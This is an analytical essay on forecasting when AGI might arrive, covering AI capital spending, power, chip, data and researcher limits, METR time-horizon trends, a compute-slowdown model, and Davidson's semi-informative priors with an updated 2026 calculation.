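Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of up to $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, so their planned spending for 2026 is about 1.8 times as high. If a dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, the compute they buy grows about 2.7x a year, close to the 2.5x growth Epoch AI found in chip sales.

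Another four years of 1.8x annual growth would take annual spending to nearly $8 trillion in 2030, more than 7% of the world's current output. Paying for this growth is already getting harder. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they bring in. The $3 trillion in commitments, which also covers Oracle, makes a sudden stop less likely, but it includes leases of up to 30 years, so it isn't a guide to how fast annual spending will grow.

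Companies that spend more than they earn depend on lenders and shareholders, who became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. The spending plans above predate the worst of the fall, so they don't show whether companies will cut back in 2027.

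Developers can probably afford to keep increasing training compute at roughly the present rate until 2028. Todd projects that by about then, a developer could train a model on 2 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as GPT-4, for about $6 billion, on a cluster of chips costing about $60 billion. This projection already allows for some slowing, since it assumes growth of only about 3x a year since GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would require trillions of dollars of investment, so growth after 2028 depends on what AI earns.

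### Electricity and chips

80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028 if they keep selling at their current rate. Other forecasts for that year range from 3.5% to 8.4%. From 4%, scaling up another tenfold by 2030 would take 40% of US electricity.

That calculation assumes chips don't become more efficient. OpenAI's compute grew about 16-fold in two years, while the power capacity of its data centres grew 9.5-fold. At that rate of improvement, ten times the compute needs between six and seven times the power, or about a quarter of US electricity. The United States would still have to build many power plants. It has about 1,230 gigawatts of capacity and expects to add about 160 between 2024 and 2028. A quarter of the resulting total is about 350 gigawatts.

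Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI models, so developers could pay two or three times the normal price for it. That would make more power projects worthwhile, including ones outside the United States. Permits and a shortage of skilled workers seem more likely to delay these projects than to stop them.

Chips may be harder to get. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently, it used most of its advanced production lines for phone chips, so it could increase AI chip production much faster than total chip production by moving capacity over from phones. AI chips now use about half of that advanced capacity. After one more doubling they will use all of it, and their growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories.

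Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits onto the chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd suggests that even at full capacity, ASML might make only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. The 20% figure comes largely from remarks by one industry analyst, Dylan Patel. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, the total computing power of new chips grows about 1.56x a year (1.2 × 1.3). At that rate, a tenfold increase takes more than five years.

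The slowdown would reach the leading developers gradually. The stock of installed chips would keep growing faster than 1.56x a year for a few years, because sales in 2029 would still be large compared with everything sold earlier. A developer could also take a larger share of the chips, since the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If one of them doubled its share over three years while the total grew 1.56x a year, its compute would grow about 2x a year.

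Construction time matters even before the factories reach their limit. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow 10x a year, which Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer was unrealistic. He thought a hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, which would require growth of nearly 5x a year.

### Data and researchers

Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount of training text grows roughly as the square root of compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter uses about 18 trillion tokens, and one of 10^30 would use a hundred times as many. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. At the same ratio, that is enough text for a run of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. On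 Todd's projection, developers reach that size around 2028.

Developers can also get more data by having models write it. A developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on those. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much slower for subjects like business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. A shortage of data will therefore probably limit which abilities keep improving more than it limits how much compute developers can use.

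The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, or roughly 1.8x a year. At that rate it would have about 50,000 in 2030 and nearly a million in 2035. Todd thinks the research workforce can easily keep growing until the end of the decade, but that its growth will probably slow in the early 2030s, when companies run short of talented people to hire. The date is very approximate because researchers are hard to count.

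These limits also affect each other, since a shortage of chips for experiments slows algorithmic progress. Todd estimates that if compute growth drops to about 50% a year, progress that recently took two years would take three to five, or five to seven if workforce growth also slows sharply.

### The arrival date with a slowdown

At a steady 12x a year, effective compute takes 3.7 years to go from 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP. Suppose instead that it grows 12x a year for two years and then 3x. (Growth of 3x could mean 1.56x from chips and a little over 1.9x from better methods.) After two years it has risen 144-fold, which leaves a factor of about 69, so the total is

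2 + log(69.4) / log(3) = 5.9 years

| When growth drops from 12x to 3x a year | Years to 10^30 FLOP | Years to 10^33 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| After three years | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| After two years | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| After one year | 7.1 | 13.4 |

The slowdown makes errors in the threshold matter more. If growth falls to 3x a year, setting the threshold a thousand times too low makes the forecast more than six years too early, compared with 2.8 years without the slowdown. Forecasters who expect growth to reach the threshold before 2028 can mostly ignore the limits, but with a higher threshold, the forecast depends mostly on them.

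### Todd's argument that the chance of AGI will peak

Todd argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while compute and research are growing fastest, and that they can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. He concludes that the chance per year should be highest in the next few years, rather than equal across the next twenty. If nobody has built AI that can contribute substantially to AI research by 2028 to 2032, the yearly chance should fall considerably.

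Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within each order of magnitude of effective compute from 10^26 to 10^36 FLOP. If effective compute grows 12x a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, the chance of AGI arriving is about 11% a year. If growth slows to 3x a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, the chance falls to about 5%.

This peak requires the yearly chance of AGI to depend on percentage growth. Someone who thinks each experiment has the same small chance of producing AGI should expect the yearly chance to keep rising after growth slows, because laboratories will still run more experiments each year than the year before. The peak therefore depends on the assumption of diminishing returns as well as on the slowdown. That assumption seems reasonable, given the scaling laws and the evidence that ideas get harder to find.

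If there is no major pause, Todd very roughly gives a 40% chance to AI with transformative effects arriving within the next few years. He gives 30% to it arriving later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including decades in which AI improves at clearly defined tasks but can't do long, ill-defined work. He says these estimates can change by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

Todd takes seriously the objection that AI could pay for its own growth. He puts the annualised revenue of the frontier AI companies at about $100 billion in the autumn of 2026. Revenue grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. At 5.5x a year, it would reach $10 trillion in under three years, enough for the companies to fund training runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars, as well as factories and power plants. TSMC spent only about $150 billion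 on factories and equipment over the last five years, so this spending could rise a lot.

More money can't immediately produce more lithography machines, however, because ASML and its suppliers have to expand first. The growth in revenue may not last either. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence, but the objection holds only if revenue grows for several more years at rates that no company of this size has sustained.

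The slowdown could also come sooner if revenue stops growing. If AI stays weak at messy work, it will remain a tool. If it makes programmers ten times faster at coding, but coding is only half their job, they get less than twice as much done overall. Once companies have automated the tasks with checkable answers, revenue would level off, cheaper open models would catch up, and investors would have less reason to pay for larger training runs.

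Progress might also continue if growth in compute and research talent slowed, but the past rate of advances doesn't give much reason to expect that. Todd counts a new source of progress every one or two years, such as training models to reason, and more fundamental advances about once a decade. He expects new sources to appear because compute and research talent keep increasing.

### A model of compute and time horizons

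Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI. They measure ability by METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

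Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon H depends only on effective training compute:

H = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation is a version of the Jones equation with experiment compute, E, in place of researchers:

dA/dt ∝ E^λ × A^φ

Here λ measures how much experiment compute helps, and φ is again below 1. Leaving out researchers is a strong assumption, because it makes compute the bottleneck in research and rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. The forecasts apply only until such a singularity happens, if one ever does.

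The derivation starts with the first equation. The growth rate of the time horizon is

growth of H = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. All the growth rates are continuous, so they add up.

Next, the second equation links A to E. Dividing it by A gives a growth rate for A proportional to E^λ × A^(φ − 1). If E grows steadily, this settles at a constant value, because the extra experiments eventually just offset the increasing difficulty:

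growth of A = λ / (1 − φ) × growth of E

It gets close to this value within months while compute is growing as fast as it has been. Finally, if developers divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate as total research compute. Then

growth of H = s × (1 + λ / (1 − φ)) × growth of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If the formula is right, s must have been constant too, which means F is a power law. If s stays constant after 2025, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

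For OpenAI, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If that continued, a fall in compute growth to 2x a year would also reduce growth in time horizons to 2x a year, so they would double every twelve months instead of every seven.

#### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that within a family of language models trained with the same methods, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and that the slope is the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other time horizons from benchmark scores.

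A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The corrected slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

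That is reasonable support for a power law, though it comes from only two families. The test doesn't cover the second equation, because methods don't change within a family. It doesn't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute alone, which is the assumption that matters most for the forecast.

The slope also puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year, close to Ho's earlier estimate of 3x. But the 95% range runs from 1.9x to 37x, so the agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate.

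#### The forecast

To project future compute, the researchers used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information in 2025, and assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

With this slowdown, AI reaches a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% time horizon of one month comes seven years later than the old trend implies. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% one, so more of its growth to one month happens at the slower rate.

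Letting s fall as compute grows fits the flattening in the data slightly better, but it raises the delay for a 50% time horizon of one week from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore sensitive to a small bend in the line that is barely detectable in 30 data points.

Adding researchers back into the model made less difference. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth in the model would reduce growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation assumes human researchers, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that gets much of its research labour from AI.

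### Time horizons since 2024

Since the model came out, METR has added longer tasks to its test and re-estimated the trend. Growth was already faster in 2024 and 2025 than over the whole period, though this was harder to see at the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, thought progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated the pace at about 10x a year.

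| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (2026) | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6x |
| METR | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9x |
| Greenblatt | 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5x |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 and 2025 | 3.5 months | 11x |

If the ratio were about 1, compute would have had to grow about as fast as time horizons, at roughly 7x to 11x a year, but it doesn't seem to have. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4x a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Anthropic's may have grown about 6x a year, if its spending rose 4x and chips provided 1.49 times as much compute per dollar. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, in its November 2026 investigation of Anthropic, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not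 cause the company's recent acceleration.

Individual models may be exceptions. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos could have made its large jump because Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing. That increase wouldn't explain an acceleration that started two years earlier.

So the strict form of the model, in which growth in time horizons is always the same multiple of growth in compute, looks wrong for this period. How this affects forecasts depends on why time horizons started growing faster.

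#### A temporary catch-up

In 2024, reinforcement learning was easy to scale up because it used only a tiny share of training compute. According to 80,000 Hours, it now uses more than half and can grow only as fast as total training compute. On this account, the acceleration in time horizons was temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, which is roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

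The start of the acceleration fits this well. Epoch AI found that, on the three measures that sped up, two straight lines fit best, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models. There was a jump between the lines, and the one for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. A lasting change in pace would produce a steeper line, but so would a catch-up that took two years.

The predicted slowdown hadn't clearly arrived by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

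#### AI help with research

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, though METR calls this estimate very uncertain. If it is roughly right, research labour is speeding up progress and compute isn't the only bottleneck, which contradicts the model's second equation.

The reasoning catch-up alone can't easily explain this, because METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025, when most of the early gains from reasoning models occurred. But METR warns that growth in the baseline period may have been unusually low. Outsiders also can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

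#### The measurements themselves

Recent time horizons are very uncertain because METR ran short of tasks that the best models fail. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

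The tasks are also neater than most jobs. They have clear goals that a computer can score, and METR compares the AI with someone new to the project, not with an experienced employee. A 50% time horizon of two hours also doesn't mean the AI has even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. In the November update, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI systems were useful.

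Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that progress on real work is much slower, citing OpenAI's internal data. In that data, the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

The choice of 80% seems to matter a lot. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's kind of curve through those two points for each month gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's pace. But on the same curves, the 80% time horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to fix the curve that far from the data, so this is only a rough check.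 Still, it suggests that OpenAI's agents are getting much better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable at easy ones, and that Naam's objection is strongest for work that needs reliability.

#### What happens to the forecast

The 50% time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so it needs 3.8 more doublings to reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. It would get there in early 2028 at the old pace of 196 days per doubling, or in mid-2027 at 131 days. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the range, it would get there in late 2028 at the old pace. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled only starts around 2028, so it can't change these dates much, and 2033 now looks several years too late for tasks like METR's.

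The 80% time horizon is further from reaching a month. Todd puts it at about three hours in September 2026, which is 5.8 doublings short. At the old pace, it reaches a month in late 2029. If growth halves at the start of 2029, it reaches a month in 2030.

A slowdown in compute growth would delay longer time horizons much more than shorter ones, and the size of the delay depends on why growth in time horizons accelerated. Suppose compute growth eventually falls to 1.56x a year. If reinforcement learning was a temporary catch-up and time horizons go back to growing at the same rate as compute, they would double about every 19 months. If they keep growing as fast relative to compute as they have since 2023 (6.9x for every 4x growth in compute), they would double about every 13 months. If AI systems have started to replace human research labour, time horizons could grow increasingly fast relative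 to compute, and compute growth would no longer be enough to predict them.

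## Turning resource growth into a probability for each date

Growth projections give the size of the largest training run in each future year. A forecaster who knew how much training compute AGI needs could work out a date from these projections, but estimates range from about 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, so forecasters can only give a probability for each date.

One way to estimate the probability of human-level AI by a given year is to spread probability over the resource levels it might require, then add up the probability on those that growth will pass by that year. Davidson tried to use less evidence in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received one message a year about how much effort had gone into AI research and whether anybody had built AGI. He asked what probability this person should give, at the end of 2020, to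 AGI by the end of 2036.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's problem of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any observations. After N successes and no failures, the probability of another success is then (N + 1) / (N + 2).

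For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. Davidson counted from 1956, which gave 64 failures by the end of 2020. By the same rule, the probability that the next year also fails is 65/66, then 66/67 for the year after that, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities for 16 years gives 65/81, or about 80%, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

Laplace's rule is too optimistic about the early years of AI research. Starting in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. Its estimate for 2036 is too optimistic for the same reason: the only evidence it counts against AGI arriving next year is the 64 years without success. It doesn't account for the fact that ambitious research projects usually take decades.

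The early figures also depend on how long a trial lasts. With trials of one month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises to 99%. (The figure for 2036 stays at about 20%, because shorter trials multiply the past failures and the future attempts equally.)

### A lower starting chance

Davidson kept Laplace's approach but let the forecaster choose the starting point. The first-trial probability sets the chance of success before any failures. A second number, which he calls virtual successes, sets how fast that chance falls as failures come in:

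chance on the next trial = 1 / (1 / first-trial probability + failures / virtual successes)

The term "virtual success" comes from treating the forecaster's initial beliefs as if they were observations. Using Laplace's rule is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. Starting with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to having seen one success and 299 failures.

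Suppose the first trial has a 1/100 chance of success, and the first hundred trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance on the next trial falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, which seems too small a drop. With 0.1, it falls to 1/1,100, which seems too large a drop given that the failures weren't very surprising. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1.

With one virtual success, the probabilities of failure again cancel when multiplied together, which leaves a simple formula:

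P = future trials / (b + past trials + future trials)

Here b is 1 / first-trial probability − 1. It is also the number of trials that gives even odds of success, as judged at the start. Laplace's rule has b = 1, which gives 16 / (1 + 64 + 16), the same 20% as before. With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, b is 299 and the result is

16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%

The 1/300 comes mainly from a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific and engineering fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for selection bias, Davidson gave AGI a 25% chance in its first hundred years, which corresponds to 1/300. Counting how rarely a technology has transformed work and society suggested an upper limit of 1/130. The research group AI Impacts found that mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance each year of resolving a notable open conjecture, but Davidson considered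 this comparison the least informative.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | The same with half a virtual success | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 8.0% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The result varies much more down the table than across it. A forecaster who expected AGI to take about a thousand years has learned very little from 64 years of failure, so the choice of start date hardly matters.

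Around 2000, $1 billion could first buy a machine as fast as the brain, based on Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second. One could also argue for a much earlier start, since people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year from 5000 BC would cut the probability from 4.2% to 0.2%, but this treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by technological progress, the time before 1956 counted as about 139 modern years, and the probability fell only to 3.1%.

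### Counting research instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years, based on the Jones equation.

If researcher-years grow 11% a year, each year contains log(1.11) / log(1.01), or about 10.5, such trials. That makes 671 trials from 1956 to 2020 and 168 from 2020 to 2036.

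The new definition also needs a new b, and Davidson converted the old one. When he settled on even odds after 299 years, he was thinking of a typical field of research, so he asked how fast effort grows in a typical field. He used 4.3% a year, the growth in the effective number of American researchers since 1930. At that rate a year contains 4.23 trials, so 299 years contain about 1,265. The probability is then

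168 / (1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8.0%

If AI research had grown at the assumed norm of 4.3% a year, the probability would have stayed at 4.2%. It is higher only because AI research grew faster than that, so the result depends on the norm chosen. Some individual fields have grown at 8.6% a year. Using that as the norm raises b to about 2,480 and lowers the probability to 5.1%.

### Counting compute

The third definition is a 1% rise in the compute used for the largest training run so far. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but found that harder to measure and forecast.

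He needed an exchange rate between research and compute to convert b again. Based on OpenAI's study of image recognition, he assumed that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute. Even odds therefore require five times as many compute trials as research trials, so b is 5 × 1,265, or 6,325.

Percentage rises have to be measured from a starting level above zero, and Davidson used the computation that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude. Training GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million instead of $1, which adds 6.7 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude equals 231 successive rises of 1%, so the total of 17.7 comes to 4,087 past trials.

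He assumed that the price would fall another hundredfold by 2036. His cautious spending assumption, a $100 million training run, gives 772 future trials, while a $100 billion run gives 1,466.

| One trial | b | Past trials, to 2020 | Future trials, to 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 299 | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 1% more cumulative researcher-years | 1,265 | 671 | 168 | 8.0% |
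| 1% more compute in the largest run, reaching $100 million | 6,325 | 4,087 | 772 | 6.9% |
| The same, reaching $100 billion | 6,325 | 4,087 | 1,466 | 12% |

### What growth and failure each do

In these calculations, faster growth in compute or researchers means more trials in the years ahead, which raises the probability of human-level AI by a given date. But if growth was also fast in the past, more trials have already failed, which lowers each remaining trial's chance of success.

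Suppose research has always grown k times as fast as in a typical field, measured in trials per year. The formula becomes

P = 16k / (299 + 64k + 16k)

At 11% growth, k is about 2.5. The probability rises from 3.2% at 3% growth to 11% at 21% growth, so the first effect is larger. But each further increase in growth adds less, and however large k gets, the probability can't exceed 16/80, or 20%. This limit equals Laplace's answer because, when past effort is huge compared with b, the probability depends on the record of failure and no longer on the initial belief. To get above 20%, research would have to grow faster after 2020 than before, or the counting would have to start later.

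The same 64 years of failure count for more when trials are defined by inputs that grew quickly. By 2020 they had cut the chance per trial by 18% if trials are calendar years, by 35% if they are rises in researcher-years, and by 39% if they are rises in compute. If one doubling of compute is worth as much as one doubling of research, b for compute falls to 1,265 and failure cuts the chance per trial by 76%. But the probability with a $100 million run rises to 13%, because each trial started out five times as likely to succeed.

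This is also why a later starting date matters so much under optimistic assumptions. On Davidson's most optimistic assumptions for research effort, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability from 15% to 25%.

### Davidson's combined estimate

After varying the other inputs, Davidson arrived at these ranges for AGI by 2036:

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
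| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 13% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

His central figure for compute is well above the 7% in the calculation because he averaged several approaches and gave the $100 billion run equal weight. Two of the approaches set b from biology. One puts even odds at the computation of a human upbringing (10^24 FLOP) and gives 12% by 2036. The other puts even odds at the computation of evolution (10^41 FLOP) and gives 17%.

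The evolution version gives a higher probability despite its much higher threshold because it starts counting failed trials later. Davidson started that count at 10^21 FLOP, roughly what it takes to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, reasoning that developers would need at least that long to debug one. GPT-3 had used only about 300 times as much, so hardly any trials had failed yet. In the upbringing version, counting starts in 1956, and by 2020 training runs had almost reached the amount of compute at which AGI had even odds, without producing it.

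To combine the definitions, he gave each an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights for how well each had predicted the lack of AGI by 2020. On the simple calculations above, the probability of no AGI by then was 82% for calendar years, 65% for researcher-years and 61% for compute. It was 100% if AGI is impossible. The adjustment raises the weight on impossibility from 10% to about 14% and lowers the weight on compute the most, because the compute definition gave the highest probability of AGI by 2020.

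Davidson says the weights are based on intuition. The low end of the range, 1%, combines several pessimistic choices, with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and no role for compute. The high end, 18%, combines several optimistic ones, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late starting dates, and the assumption that the $100 billion run happens. For many decisions the range matters more than the 8%, since a precaution that is not worth taking at 1% can be well worth taking at 18%.

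After 2036 the curve rises slowly. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, gives central probabilities of about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. The rise is slow partly because Davidson assumed that growth in researchers would fall to about 4% a year after 2036 and that spending on the largest run would stop rising, so later decades contain fewer trials.

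Davidson concludes that past failure alone can't justify a very low probability. In his framework, a probability much below 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

### The compute version from the end of 2026

Davidson's cautious assumption about compute has proved too low. It combined a hundredfold fall in the price of compute with $100 million of spending, which implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so nearly all the trials he expected over sixteen years took place in five.

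The original calculation below uses Davidson's formula with assumed inputs to estimate the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 if nobody has built it by the end of 2026. Davidson has not published this result.

Suppose the largest run by the end of 2026 used 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4. That adds 815 trials since GPT-3, for a total of 4,902. Suppose also that the largest run then grows 4x a year through 2028, and 2x a year after that as chips and money get scarcer. It reaches about 4 × 10^30 FLOP at the end of 2036, which takes 836 more trials. With b still at 6,325,

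836 / (6,325 + 4,902 + 836) = 6.9%

This happens to match the result from 2020, but it covers ten years instead of sixteen.

| Growth of the largest run, 2027 to 2036 | Largest run at the end of 2036 | Probability if one research doubling is worth 5 compute doublings | If it is worth 1 | If it is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.5% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 4x a year to 2028, then 2x | 4 × 10^30 FLOP | 6.9% | 12% | 4.5% |
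| 4x a year | 10^33 FLOP | 11% | 18% | 7.4% |

The size of the largest run in 2026 is uncertain, but starting from 5 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^27, with the same growth afterwards, changes the central result by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Six more years without AGI lowered the chance per trial by only 7%, even though compute grew more than three-thousandfold in that time.

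The yearly probability is about 1.2% in 2027 and 2028, and about 0.6% in each later year. This peak, which Todd describes, results from slower growth after 2028, since the chance per trial hardly changes over the decade.

The exchange rate between research and compute also needs updating. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year while cumulative researcher-years grow 11% a year, efficiency doubles more than ten times for each doubling of research. One doubling of research is then worth about ten doublings of compute rather than five, and the central probability drops to 4.5%. If efficiency grows 6x a year, it drops to about 3%. Faster algorithmic progress lowers the probability here, even though it would normally be a reason to expect AGI sooner. The difficulty of AGI in researcher-years stays fixed, so better returns to research only make compute look less important.

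The other two definitions give lower figures for the same decade, about 2.6% for calendar years and 5% for researcher-years growing at 11%.

### Spreading probability between two thresholds

Davidson's formula suits a forecaster who has no idea how much compute would be more than enough. Others have an estimate, such as Cotra, who gave a 90% probability that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. A forecaster who has a minimum and a maximum, but no view on which amounts between them are more likely, can use a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude in that range the same probability.

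Davidson tried this with a floor of 10^21 FLOP and a ceiling of 10^41. He set aside 20% of the probability for thresholds above the ceiling, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 orders of magnitude. This gave a 15% chance by 2036 with a $100 million run and 29% with a $100 billion run, higher than any of his other approaches gave.

The calculation works for any distribution over thresholds, including Cotra's weighted anchors:

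P = probability between today's level and the future level / probability above today's level

Under the assumptions of the 2026 calculation, training runs have already covered the first six orders of magnitude above the floor. Those orders held 24% of the probability, leaving 76%. The next 3.6 orders hold 14.4%, so the chance that they will be enough, given that the first six were not, is 14.4% divided by 76%, or 19%.

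The important difference from Davidson's formula is how each treats failure to reach AGI. The table shows the probability that AGI arrives within the next order of magnitude of compute, given that it hasn't arrived yet. For a fair comparison, b in Davidson's formula is set so that it also puts 80% of the probability below 10^41 FLOP, counting from 10^21.

| Compute reached without AGI | Davidson's formula | Log-uniform |
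|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 17% | 4% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8% | 5% |
| 10^33 FLOP | 6% | 8% |
| 10^39 FLOP | 4% | 14% |

In Davidson's formula, each failure is evidence that AGI is harder than the forecaster thought. In a log-uniform distribution, a failure only rules out one possible threshold. Since AGI is still assumed to probably arrive before compute reaches the ceiling, the amount needed to rerun evolution, each remaining order of magnitude becomes more likely to be the one that's enough. That increase depends entirely on trusting the ceiling, so a forecaster who isn't confident that rerunning evolution would be enough has no reason to become more optimistic as runs keep failing.

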